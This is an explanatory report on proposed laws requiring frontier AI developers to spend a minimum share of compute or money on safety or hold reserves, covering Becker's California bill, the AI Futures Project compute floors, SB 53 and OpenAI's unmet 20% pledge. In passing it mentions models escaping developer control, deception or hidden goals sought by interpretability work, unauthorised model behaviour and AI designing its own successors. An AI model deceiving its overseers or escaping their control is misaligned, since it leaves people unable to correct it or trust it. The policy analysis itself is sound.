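# Required safety spending and reserves for AI developers: effects on compliance and solvency

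## What is a safety spending or reserve requirement, and why would a government impose one?

A safety spending requirement is a law that requires an AI developer to devote at least a set amount of money or computing power to making its systems safe. A reserve requirement makes the developer set money aside, usually to pay for harm that its systems may cause. No AI developer has yet been subject to such a rule, so any judgment about whether these requirements would make developers safer, and whether developers could bear them, has to draw on proposals, developers' own figures, economic models and the record of other industries. KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) describes a bill by the state senator Josh Becker that would make major developers dedicate a percentage of their research to safety.

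Such laws target frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Statutes usually define these developers by how much compute they use for training, and often also by revenue. Compute is computing power, measured in chip time or operations. Developers need it to train, study and run their models.

### Three kinds of rule

A spending floor is a legal minimum that a firm must spend on safety. Lawmakers usually set it as a share of a larger amount, called the base, such as revenue, research spending or research compute. Safety spending divided by the base is the safety share. The choice of base can matter as much as the percentage. For a firm with $40bn of revenue and a $20bn research budget, 10% of revenue and 20% of research both come to $4bn, but the first requirement grows with sales and the second with research. Under the second, every extra dollar of non-safety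 research requires the firm to spend another 25 cents on safety, so the floor works partly as a tax on research. Money spent under a floor leaves the firm to pay for researchers, outside laboratories or cloud computing, and profit falls by the full amount unless the firm cuts other spending.

A compute floor is a spending floor measured in computing power, and a firm can meet it without spending more cash. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a developer's chips among customers, capability research (training stronger models and testing better methods) and safety research, so more chip time for one use leaves less for the others. In Gan's model, moving a chip to safety research directly increases safety work by the same amount whether the chip comes from customers or capability research. Taking chips from customers doesn't change when new capabilities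 arrive, but taking them from capability research delays them. The delay gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also lengthens the firm's exposure to models that are already risky.

A reserve requirement obliges a firm to hold cash, or assets it can sell easily, for a stated purpose such as compensating victims. The firm still owns the money and may earn interest on it, but cannot spend it on wages or chips. People often confuse this with a capital requirement, which obliges a firm to fund a minimum part of its business with owners' money, so that owners absorb losses before creditors do. A firm with $100 of assets and $90 of debt can lose $10 before its creditors suffer; if the law makes it fund $20 of those assets with owners' money, it can lose $20. Unlike a reserve, that $20 can be spent on data centres as soon as it arrives. Neither rule requires the firm to spend anything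 on safety research. A government would impose them in the hope that owners with more to lose will take more care, and that victims will have more to claim against.

Any of these can come with timing rules. A phase-in period is the time over which a requirement rises to its full level, say from 8% to 20% over three years. A catch-up obligation requires a firm to make up for past underspending in later periods. For example, a firm that was required to spend $4bn but spent $3bn would have to spend an extra $1bn the next year.

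### What it means to bear a rule, and to comply with one

A firm can fail by becoming insolvent or by running out of cash. Solvency means having assets worth more than debts, so a firm that owns $50bn of data centres and owes $30bn is solvent. Liquidity means having enough cash to pay bills when they fall due, and the same firm is short of it if $5bn falls due on Friday and it has $1bn in the bank. A reserve requirement does not change solvency on the day it takes effect, because the cash stays on the firm's books, but it reduces the cash the firm can use. A spending floor reduces both solvency and liquidity over time. Liquidity is fragile for AI developers because of their fixed commitments, also called take-or-pay contracts, under which they must pay for computing capacity whether or not they use it. A firm with large fixed commitments therefore cannot save much by switching chips off.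 If a firm comes close to failure, the regulator may choose not to enforce the rule against it, which is known as forbearance.

Compliance can be formal or substantive. Formal compliance means meeting the letter of a rule, as when a developer moves its existing spam-filter team into a budget line called "safety". This is an example of relabelling, which means counting existing or unrelated spending as safety spending. Substantive compliance means producing the extra safety the rule was meant to produce, as when a developer hires people to test for dangerous behaviour it would not otherwise have looked for. A firm can also improve safety without formally complying, as when it finds a cheap and effective safety method and so spends less than a spending floor requires.

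### The case for intervening

Companies already have reasons to make safe products. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists reputation, lawsuits, regulation and customers who will pay more for safety. It adds that the people who run AI companies care about their effect on the world. The argument for a legal minimum is that these incentives fall short of what society would want.

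An AI developer bears only part of the harm its systems could cause, and it tends to give too little weight to the rest. Askell and colleagues give the example of faulty car brakes, which injure pedestrians and other drivers as well as the car's buyer. Similarly, an AI system with a badly specified goal, built into a critical service, could hurt many people who never dealt with its developer. A firm's own losses are also limited to what it can pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, treats this judgment-proof problem as a main cause of underinvestment.

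Developers also have an incentive to be first. The first firm to bring a very capable general model to market may win customers, data, talent and investors that later firms cannot easily win back. Chips and staff assigned to safety are at least partly unavailable for that race. If one firm cuts its safety work to move faster, its rivals have reason to do the same, and they may all end up with riskier systems and roughly the same places in the race. Friedman quotes Elon Musk, the head of the developer xAI, who said he had held back on AI and humanoid robots until he decided they were coming whether he took part or not. That is an anecdote, but developers' own documents also suggest that competition affects their choices. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its compute, among other things, and wrote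 that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pace.

Askell and colleagues concede that moving first is not always an advantage, because a follower can use the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If rivals can copy a new capability within months, speed is worth less and developers face less pressure to skimp on safety.

Copying weakens the incentive to do safety research. Friedman points out that one firm's use of a tool for controlling AI behaviour doesn't limit anyone else's, and that competitors can often copy or reverse-engineer such a tool. The inventor therefore pays the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the benefit. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that exploratory safety research has large upfront costs, which makes the problem worse. (Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and argues for compulsory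 insurance.) Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a similar result with a formal model in which one provider sells access to several competing businesses. The provider's safety work lowers costs for all of those businesses, but the provider has to bargain for a share of the gain. With subscription pricing and half of the bargaining power, it counts only about half of their gain when it decides how much to invest. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic output or bad advice, but not catastrophes.

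Trout thinks, though, that the market already gives firms a fair amount of incentive to fix everyday errors. A firm that stopped its chatbot inventing facts would win customers, so firms spend heavily on the problem, and safety is hard to separate from product quality. Work to prevent rare disasters brings no such reward. As evidence that it is neglected, Trout cites reports of developers rushing their tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more or much more priority. The survey measures opinion, so it can't show how much more would be right. But if a spending floor counts all safety work equally, some of the required money will go to work that firms would have done anyway.

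The three kinds of rule address different parts of this argument. A spending floor that binds every competitor helps most with the race, because no firm falls behind by spending what its rivals must also spend. That protection does not extend to competition from firms outside the law's reach. A floor helps with copying only if firms share what they learn. It does nothing to make a firm pay for harm to outsiders, which is the problem a reserve or capital requirement addresses.

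### The case against

A regulator would like to require a low probability of serious harm, but Askell and colleagues warn that even people who understand the technical details may find an AI system's safety extremely difficult to measure. So the regulator requires a countable input, such as dollars or chip hours, and the firm gets credit for effort instead of results. Two developers could each spend $4bn, one on research that changes how it builds models and the other on tests it knows its models will pass, and both would comply. A firm that wants to keep compliance costs low will also prefer projects that help its products. Tsoy finds that a legal minimum never lowers total safety investment, but that model assumes that every extra unit of investment reduces accidents and that enforcement is perfect. Critics of input rules doubt both assumptions.

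The law may also set the wrong share, since nobody knows the right one. The measured share depends on how compute is counted. When compute served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work, and a different convention would have given a higher safety share. Compute may be a poor measure of safety work anyway. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's caveat that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on chips. A compute floor would push a firm toward safety research that uses a lot of chips, whether or not it is the best kind.

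Numbers written into statutes also become outdated. Friedman gives the example of a rule that applies only to models above a certain size, which could miss dangerous models once developers learn to build them smaller. A percentage has the opposite problem, because the required amount changes with its base whether or not there is more useful work to do. Gan reports that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $1.39bn to $5.56bn in the year to mid-2026. A safety budget set as a constant share of that spending would also have had to quadruple, and it seems unlikely that any firm could have found four times as many good safety researchers in twelve months.

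The case for a spending floor depends largely on what holds safety research back. If people and ideas are scarce, most of the required spending would be wasted, but if money and chips are scarce, it could achieve a good deal. Trout leans towards the second view for exploratory work, because whole subfields, such as methods for safely using AI systems that one does not trust, are only a few years old or less. Trout is more sceptical about reserves, and thinks the heads of OpenAI or xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20bn in cash at all times. This is an appeal to intuition, but supporters of reserves still need to explain whose decisions would change.

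A badly designed requirement can do harm, and so can having none. In Tsoy's model, a minimum that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market, and Friedman worries that when a developer fails, its staff and assets may pass to less scrupulous owners. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Supporters of a minimum can fairly reply that spending and reserves are at least visible before anything goes wrong, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards.

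### An invented developer

This report uses an invented developer with invented numbers to show what such rules would do.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $40bn |
| Research compute | $20bn a year |
| of which safety (6%) | $1.2bn a year |
| Compute for serving customers | $12bn a year |
| Other costs | $10bn a year |
| Operating loss | $2bn a year |
| Cash held | $30bn |
| Fixed commitments (80% of the compute bill) | $25.6bn a year |

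The example's proportions are plausible. Customers account for 37.5% of the example developer's compute spending. Using the registration statement for Anthropic's stock market listing, Gan finds that paying customers accounted for at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The 6% safety share matches what Anthropic measured for its own research compute in one week of July 2026, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

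Suppose the law sets a compute floor that requires developers to devote at least 20% of their research compute to safety. The example developer has $20bn of research compute, so it must devote 0.20 × $20bn = $4bn to safety. It devotes $1.2bn now, so the gap is $2.8bn.

The firm could close the gap by moving chips out of capability research, which would cut that research by about 15%, from $18.8bn to $16bn, and leave the operating loss at $2bn. If it bought $2.8bn of new compute instead, it would not have to cut anything else, but the loss would grow to $4.8bn. Taking the chips from customers would remove 23% of the compute that serves them, and the firm would lose about $9.3bn of sales if revenue fell in proportion. That figure is probably too high, because a sensible firm would drop its least profitable customers first, but it suggests why managers would cut research before taking chips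 from customers. A $4bn reserve requirement would not change the loss or the research programme, but it would reduce the cash the firm can use from $30bn to $26bn.

The $2.8bn figure applies if the law fixes the base in advance, for instance at the previous year's research compute. The example developer's base is fixed in this way, at $20bn. If new safety compute counted as research compute, buying it would enlarge the base, and the developer would need $3.5bn of additional safety compute instead. That would bring its total safety compute to $4.7bn, which is 20% of $23.5bn.

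## What has been proposed, and what do developers spend on safety now?

The 20% floor in the worked example is invented, because the only bill known to contain a spending floor, the Frontier AI Safety Act, has no public percentage. Josh Becker, a Democratic state senator in California, announced the bill in October 2026, the week Anthropic filed for its stock market listing. KALW reported that it would also make major developers publish their safety investments and submit to independent verification. Becker argued for the bill by asking who would board an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing, which is a reason to act on safety but doesn't help anyone choose a percentage.

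No text of the bill appears to be public, so nobody outside Becker's office can tell how large the percentage is, which developers count as "major", or whether the bill measures research in dollars, staff or chips. There is also no public sign of a phase-in period or a catch-up obligation. For the example developer, a 10% floor on research compute would require an extra $0.8bn of safety compute a year, and a floor of one third would require an extra $5.5bn.

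As of early December, the Frontier AI Safety Act has been announced but not introduced. Legislators can propose new bills only once they return to Sacramento on 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. KALW's coverage was inconsistent on this point. Its headline said Becker was about to introduce the bill, while the story said it had already been introduced. Becker announced the bill partway through a two-day forum on what safety research exists and where the gaps are, so the percentage may still have been undecided.

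Even a bill that passes quickly could take a long time to come into force. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that a law California passes in 2027 would by default take effect in January 2028. Legislators can avoid the wait with an urgency measure, which takes effect on signing but needs two thirds of the votes in both houses. Democrats hold slightly more than that, so a few defections would defeat it. The governor could also call a special session, in which a bill needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Wiblin was writing about a different set of Californian proposals, but the same timing would apply to Becker's.

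### The call for a third of research budgets

The best-known proposed minimum for safety research spending predates all of these bills. In the 2024 *Science* paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. As evidence of neglect, they cited an estimate that only 1 to 3% of AI publications concerned safety.

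The call is better read as a judgment about priorities, because the article contains no calculation behind the figure of a third. It had no legal force. The "ethical use" it covers could include work on bias, privacy or misinformation, which a law aimed at catastrophes would probably leave out, and a developer that counted this work would find a third easier to reach. If the example developer applied the call to its research compute alone, it would need about $6.7bn of safety compute a year.

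### A floor on all compute

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a much more detailed proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*. It followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. The group wrote its proposals in about a week and called them tentative.

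The proposal's main idea is that each frontier developer would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Companies could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety.

The base here is all of a developer's compute, whereas Becker's bill and the 2024 call use research as the base. The example developer spends $32bn a year on compute, and the two minimums would change its allocation as follows.

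| Use of compute | Now | Under the 70% and 25% minimums |
|---|---|---|
| Outside customers | $12bn | $22.4bn |
| Safety research | $1.2bn | $8bn |
| Capability research | $18.8bn | $1.6bn |

Under the group's proposal, capability research would fall by more than 90%. The group intends this, because it wants to slow the development of more powerful models as well as increase safety budgets. It expects developers to keep earning money from the chips they move to customers, but it's not obvious that they could. The example developer would have to sell nearly twice as much computing to outsiders as it does today, and might have to cut its prices sharply to do so.

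The publication rule is meant to help regulators separate safety research from capability research. The group thinks this would otherwise be difficult because most projects mix the two and developers know far more about them than regulators do. Auditors would check that the developer had published the code and results from its safety compute, apart from exceptions the auditors approved, such as code that would reveal how a model is built. A firm that used this compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the results with its rivals.

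The group acknowledges a drawback to requiring publication. If a developer must publish everything, it may keep its best code and methods out of its safety experiments, making the results less informative about the models it actually runs. The group's alternative is to let the safety work stay private. Auditors would confirm that the compute went to safety and estimate how much the firm's own models would gain from the results.

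The group suggests starting the floor at about 5% rather than 25%, so that little would be lost if developers spent it all on capability research labelled as safety work, and raising it once the rules seemed to be producing safety work. Even 5% of all compute comes to $1.6bn for the example developer, $0.4bn more than it devotes to safety now. Any existing safety work it kept secret would not count towards the floor.

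The government would then adjust the minimums as models improved, using a measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. In modelling its proposal, the group assumed that the full shares would apply once AI can do all of a software engineer's work. It also assumed that the published safety research would speed up capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so even with the publication rule, it expects about a fifth of the required safety compute to work as capability research.

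The AI Futures Project would prefer a legal limit on risk to fixed shares, with several outside assessors estimating how dangerous each company's operations are. Its main objection to fixed shares is that they provide most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, when that time is least useful. A share also gives a firm no credit for specific precautions, such as withdrawing a model that it has caught misbehaving. In favour of shares, the group says that outsiders can count them, and that a government could not easily use them to punish a company it disliked, because the same percentage applies to everyone. Risk estimates are open to pressure from both governments and companies. On this view, a compute floor is a second-best rule that can be enforced sooner, which seems reasonable.

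### Ceilings are not floors

Two proposals from November 2026 also concern shares of compute, but they are not safety floors. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how companies could log every use of their chips, publish the totals every two weeks and have auditors check them. In its example, a developer cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%, and the share used to serve customers rises to 51%. Dean and Larsen wrote the forecast *AI 2027* with members of the AI Futures Project, so their ideas are not independent of the group's.

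A limit on capability research does not require developers to do more safety research. If the example developer had to keep capability research below 20% of its $32bn, it would need to free about $12.4bn of compute. It could sell all of that to customers and leave its safety work at $1.2bn. Dean and Larsen's method would still be useful for setting a minimum for safety research, because a regulator needs the same records to check a minimum as to check a maximum.

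California's Government Operations Agency made its recommendations in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report dated 16 November that has no legal force unless the legislature acts (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The recommendations include a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which means AI designing its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). According to Wiblin, companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including the share that goes to AI systems that do AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable.

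The cap would limit one way of doing research, so a developer could comply by giving the work back to human researchers, without changing its safety share. The agency's recommendations, as the governor's office and the press have described them, include no minimum for safety. This is a little surprising, because Gillian Hadfield, one of the four outside experts who advised the agency, co-authored the 2024 call to spend a third of research budgets on safety.

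The quarterly reports may matter more for spending floors than the cap does. Legislators who want to set a percentage currently have almost no data to base it on. A year of reports from every large developer would show them what share firms already spend on safety and how much it changes from quarter to quarter. It is unclear whether a bill would include the reports. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, welcomed the recommendations and named standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin noticed that he left out the cap.

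The agency did suggest one compulsory payment, a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. CalMatters reports that the surcharge would fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. It would be a levy rather than a minimum for developers' safety spending, because the state would collect the money and spend it on access to computing, whether or not that access was related to safety.

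### What the law requires now

No frontier AI law in force appears to require developers to spend a minimum amount on safety. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the think tank American Enterprise Institute, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's law, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and shows how this works. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with more than $500m of yearly revenue. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main duties:

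- publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks (large developers only);
- sending the state regular assessments of the risks from the developer's own use of its models (large developers only);
- publishing a transparency report;
- reporting safety incidents;
- setting up internal channels for whistleblowers;
- telling employees about their rights.

All of these cost money, but none specifies how much to spend. Two developers could publish equally thorough frameworks while one put 2% of its research compute into safety and the other 15%. The public might not learn the difference from the regular risk assessments either. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, large developers send summaries of these assessments to the state confidentially, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

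California has since enacted a law that could support a spending floor. SB 813, announced in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, sets up a framework for outside organisations to assess AI systems. Becker's bill would require independent verification of safety spending, and these organisations would be the obvious candidates to do it. However, their task under SB 813 is to assess the safety of systems, and checking where a company's chip hours went takes different skills.

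In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes its frontier provisions as covering transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protection and independent verifiers. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act followed in July. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), from Trahan's office, it would require transparency and incident reports, and the government would license the verifiers.

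*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes the FRONTIER Act as "a visibility bill at heart". According to the commentary, developers with $50m of revenue and $1bn of AI development spending over 36 months would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. Those above $5bn of revenue and $10bn of spending, perhaps five companies, would have to retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment.

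Applying these thresholds requires defining AI development spending and adding it up. A spending floor would need the same total as its base, so Congress would be doing part of the groundwork for a floor without adding one. The definition would need care, because a firm near the threshold has a reason to count its spending narrowly, and a firm subject to a floor would have the same reason with much more money at stake.

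Other federal proposals also leave the amount of safety spending to the developer. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarises Senator Josh Hawley's bill, which would have the Department of Energy test the most powerful models. Anthropic has circulated its own draft federal bill. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), lists testing, published safety plans, incident reports and regular outside review, but no minimum for spending.

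The closest idea to a duty to spend on safety is the "duty of care" that senators discussed in September 2026. It would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). An official could decide that a firm with a tiny safety budget was not taking reasonable steps. But the official would judge each firm after looking at its conduct, and the statute would not give developers a spending figure to plan for.

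Federal law could also remove a state floor before it took effect. The Great American AI Act draft would restrict state law for three years. The Anthropic draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. A spending floor is none of those, so it might survive. But a floor with public reports and independent checks, like Becker's, could lose the parts that make it enforceable. Wiblin thinks Congress is unlikely to override California soon, because the current session has little time left and the next one will struggle to find the votes. He sees a court challenge as the bigger risk.

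### What developers disclose

No law requires developers to publish a figure for safety spending, so the public knows only what companies choose to disclose. Anthropic measured the share of its research compute that went to safety between 13 and 20 July 2026 at 6%, the only published share that seems comparable with any of these proposals. For research driven by AI systems, the share was about 12%. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives examples of what the company counted: alignment (making models behave as people intend), interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and evaluations (testing what a model can and will do).

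The two percentages limit how much of the total compute AI-driven research can have used. Its safety compute can't exceed the safety compute in all research, so it can have used at most about half of the total (12% of one half is 6% of the whole). If it used a quarter, it accounted for 3 points of the 6%, and the safety share of all other research was 4%, compared with 12% for AI-driven research. One possible reason for such a gap is that the biggest training runs, which use a great deal of compute for capability, fall mostly outside AI-driven research, but Anthropic did not report enough to confirm this.

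The 6% probably understates Anthropic's effort, because it leaves out work that served both aims equally and because safety research, as the company points out, usually needs less compute than training very large models. But one week is a short sample, and a large training run that started or finished in July could have moved the share by several points without any change in the safety programme. Soni reports that the company will publish such measures regularly, which should help, and Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators working within the company monitor them.

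Dean and Larsen would apply a stricter rule, counting as capability compute anything with a positive effect on capabilities, even when it also helps safety. A project that was mostly about safety but made the model slightly more useful would move to the capability side, and Anthropic's 6% would presumably shrink. In their illustration, a typical developer before any slowdown uses 4% of its compute for research that does not advance capabilities and 64% for research that does. Excluding chips used for customers, misuse filters and idle time, the 4% becomes about 6%, close to the number Anthropic measured with a looser rule.

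Anthropic's safety work uses 6% of its research compute, which is less than 6% of its total compute because the company also uses its chips for other work. The AI Futures Project's 25% of total compute would therefore require more than four times Anthropic's present share, even before the publication rule excluded any secret work.

No comparable figure seems to be public for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or SpaceXAI. Anthropic has suggested that other laboratories publish the same measures. The day before Anthropic's post, OpenAI said it would begin regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models. These reports would be useful but would not show how much the company spends on safety. Even less is public about spending in dollars, and Anthropic's prospectus reportedly gives no total for safety.

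Some researchers have tried to fill the gap by counting publications. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a post on LessWrong, collected the titles and dates of research published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It used a language model to judge from each title whether the work was about safety, then estimated how the safety share of each company's output changed over time. The post warns against comparing Google DeepMind with the other two, because DeepMind's data come from a long index of papers and the others' from a selection of posts on their front pages. It suggests that DeepMind's share is closer to how researchers spend their time.

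The bigger problem is that a publication count covers only the research that firms choose to publish. Developers have commercial reasons to keep capability research secret and reputational reasons to publish safety research, so safety's share of published research is likely higher than its share of all research. A paper may also need only a few people and very little compute, while a training run that uses a tenth of the company's compute may produce no paper. These estimates can show whether a company's published research is shifting toward or away from safety, but they are a poor basis for setting a minimum for safety spending.

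### OpenAI's 20% pledge

One developer has promised a figure close to those in the proposals. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to solve within four years the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to this work.

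The promise was less generous than it looks, because "secured to date" fixed the base in July 2023 while the company's total compute kept growing. A firm that has secured 100 units of compute when it makes the promise, and uses 1,000 units over the next four years, can keep its word with 20 units, or 2% of what it used. A law that set its floor as a share of compute held on a particular date would have the same weakness, and anyone who remembered only the percentage would miss it.

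Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times been struggling for compute and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across other groups. *Fortune* then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI never delivered the promised compute and repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. It also reported that staff had no agreed way to calculate the 20%, which could have meant an even amount each year, or very little at first and most in the fourth year.

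This evidence is limited because the people *Fortune* quoted were anonymous, most of them were presumably sympathetic to the team, and OpenAI never published figures that would settle the question. Still, a co-leader of the team complained about compute under his own name, which he probably would not have done if the allocation had been generous.

In August 2024, after US senators had asked about the pledge, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". The new wording seems to apply the 20% to all of the company's compute, which would make the pledge larger. But safety efforts across a whole company can include misuse filters, security work and routine product testing, much of which OpenAI was already doing. Whether the change made the pledge stronger or weaker depends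 on definitions that OpenAI did not give, and no published figure shows whether it has kept the pledge in either form.

The failure of OpenAI's pledge does not show that a legal floor would fail, because OpenAI faced no auditor and no penalty. The pledge is more useful as a guide to drafting a floor, which needs a base that grows with the firm, a schedule for each year and a list of what counts toward it. OpenAI's pledge had none of these. SB 53 is a partial remedy for voluntary promises, since a large developer that makes materially false statements about its compliance risks a civil penalty. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including their compute disclosures in the frameworks they publish under that Act. A pledge made there would be harder to drop quietly than one in a blog post.

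### Proposed and known shares

The last column of the table converts each share into yearly safety compute for the example developer. For the 2024 call, the conversion applies the share only to research compute.

| Proposal or measurement | Safety share | Base | Status in early December 2026 | Example developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act | Not public | Research, unit not public | Announced, not formally introduced | Unknown |
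| Bengio, Hinton and co-authors, 2024 | At least one third | AI research budget | Published call, no legal force | $6.7bn |
| AI Futures Project, opening level | About 5% | All compute | Tentative proposal | $1.6bn |
| AI Futures Project, later level | About 25% | All compute | Tentative proposal | $8bn |
| OpenAI's pledge, 2023 | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 | Reportedly unmet; reworded in 2024 | No fixed equivalent |
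| Anthropic, all AI research | 6% | Research compute, one week of July 2026 | Measured by the company | $1.2bn |
| Anthropic, AI-driven research | 12% | Compute for AI-driven research, same week | Measured by the company | Part of the $1.2bn |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | No comparable figure known | | | |

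## What counts as safety spending, and how could a regulator check and enforce it?

Anthropic's 6% depends on the company's own decisions about what to call safety research. Under a legal floor, similar decisions would be worth billions of dollars to a firm. Good auditors can't make up for a loose definition, so a regulator would have to define which work counts as safety, and the base to measure it against, before it could measure anything, audit firms or fine those that fall short.

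### Which work counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) already describes the kind of harm that safety spending should prevent. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. A spending floor could count only work meant to reduce that risk, which would exclude much of what companies call safety, including most work on bias, privacy and bad advice.

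Outsiders can't see a firm's purpose directly, so the drafters would probably add a list of examples. One possible sorting follows.

| Kind of work | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research that looks for deception or hidden goals | Clear | Few customers would pay for it |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons | Clear | They look for the harms the law names |
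| Protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft | Disputed | It keeps dangerous models from criminals, but also protects the firm's property |
| Filters that block requests about weapons or hacking | Disputed | They reduce misuse, but their cost grows with sales and most of it is not research |
| Training that makes a model both more obedient and more useful | Disputed | One training run serves both aims |
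| Filters for spam, copyright and offensive language | Excluded | They protect the product and the brand |
| Office security, uptime and ordinary bug fixes | Excluded | Any software company pays for them |

Even clear cases of safety spending have commercial uses. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks also shows the firm how good a security product it has. A regulator should probably count such tests anyway, because the firm is in the best position to run them before release.

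A regulator must also decide whether security spending counts toward the floor. SB 53 already requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights. If the floor counts work that another law requires, it adds less new work than its percentage suggests, but if it excludes that work, it doesn't distinguish a firm with excellent security from one with none.

Filters run on customers' requests, so their compute falls outside the research budget. If the example developer spends a tenth of its customer-serving compute, or $1.2bn, on filters, counting that towards a floor on research compute would close almost half of the $2.8bn gap without changing what the firm does. A required share makes sense only if the spending that counts towards it is part of the total it is measured against, so filters could count towards a floor on all compute but not towards one on research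 compute.

### Work that serves both aims

Training that makes a model both more obedient and more useful is the hardest expense to classify. To teach a model to follow instructions, a developer has people or other models rate its answers, then adjusts it to produce more of the kind they rated highly. The adjusted model is less likely to ignore limits set by its operator, which makes it safer, and less likely to ignore customers' requests, which sells subscriptions. Because the same computation produces both effects, no accounting method can divide its cost between them.

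Suppose $3bn of the example developer's research compute goes to what its managers call product reliability, which means keeping the model from inventing facts, misreading instructions or stopping partway through long tasks. If the firm counts this work as safety, its reported safety compute rises from $1.2bn to $4.2bn, or 21% of its $20bn base. It then meets the 20% floor without running any new experiments. With half credit for mixed work, it would report $2.7bn, or 13.5%, and would need another $1.3bn in credited safety compute to reach the floor. With no credit, it would stay at 6%. Firms in other industries have similarly relabelled spending to meet legal minimums.

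Giving no credit for safety work that also improves the product is the hardest rule to abuse, and it is close to the one Anthropic used for its own figure. But a spending floor that used this rule would push firms away from methods that make models both safer and more useful. Those methods would be the easiest to spread, because rivals would copy them without a law.

The AI Futures Project's proposed publication rule would discourage firms from counting product work as safety, because the example developer would have to give rivals the code and results of its reliability programme. Researchers could appeal to outside auditors case by case to withhold something, and the group would instruct those auditors to ensure any capability progress was still published.

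A firm loses little when competitors read its published interpretability research, but publishing a detailed account of how it guards its model weights would help thieves, and publishing the full results of a model's biological weapons evaluation could help someone build a weapon. SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect public safety and cybersecurity. A spending floor would need a similar exception, so auditors would still have to make some of the judgments that publication was meant to spare them. Publication also doesn't ensure that research is useful, since a firm could meet its quota with thousands of routine test results.

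### Choosing the base

A base in dollars is useful because it covers salaries, outside grants and chips together. A spending floor could use the definition of AI development spending in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which counts everything a firm pays or incurs for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however the firm accounts for it. Without that last condition, a firm that bought $10bn of chips could normally spread the cost over, say, five years and report only $2bn in the first. The drawback is that the base jumps in any year when the firm buys a lot of hardware.

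The definition also includes security and evaluation, so new safety work would enlarge the base unless the law fixed it in advance.

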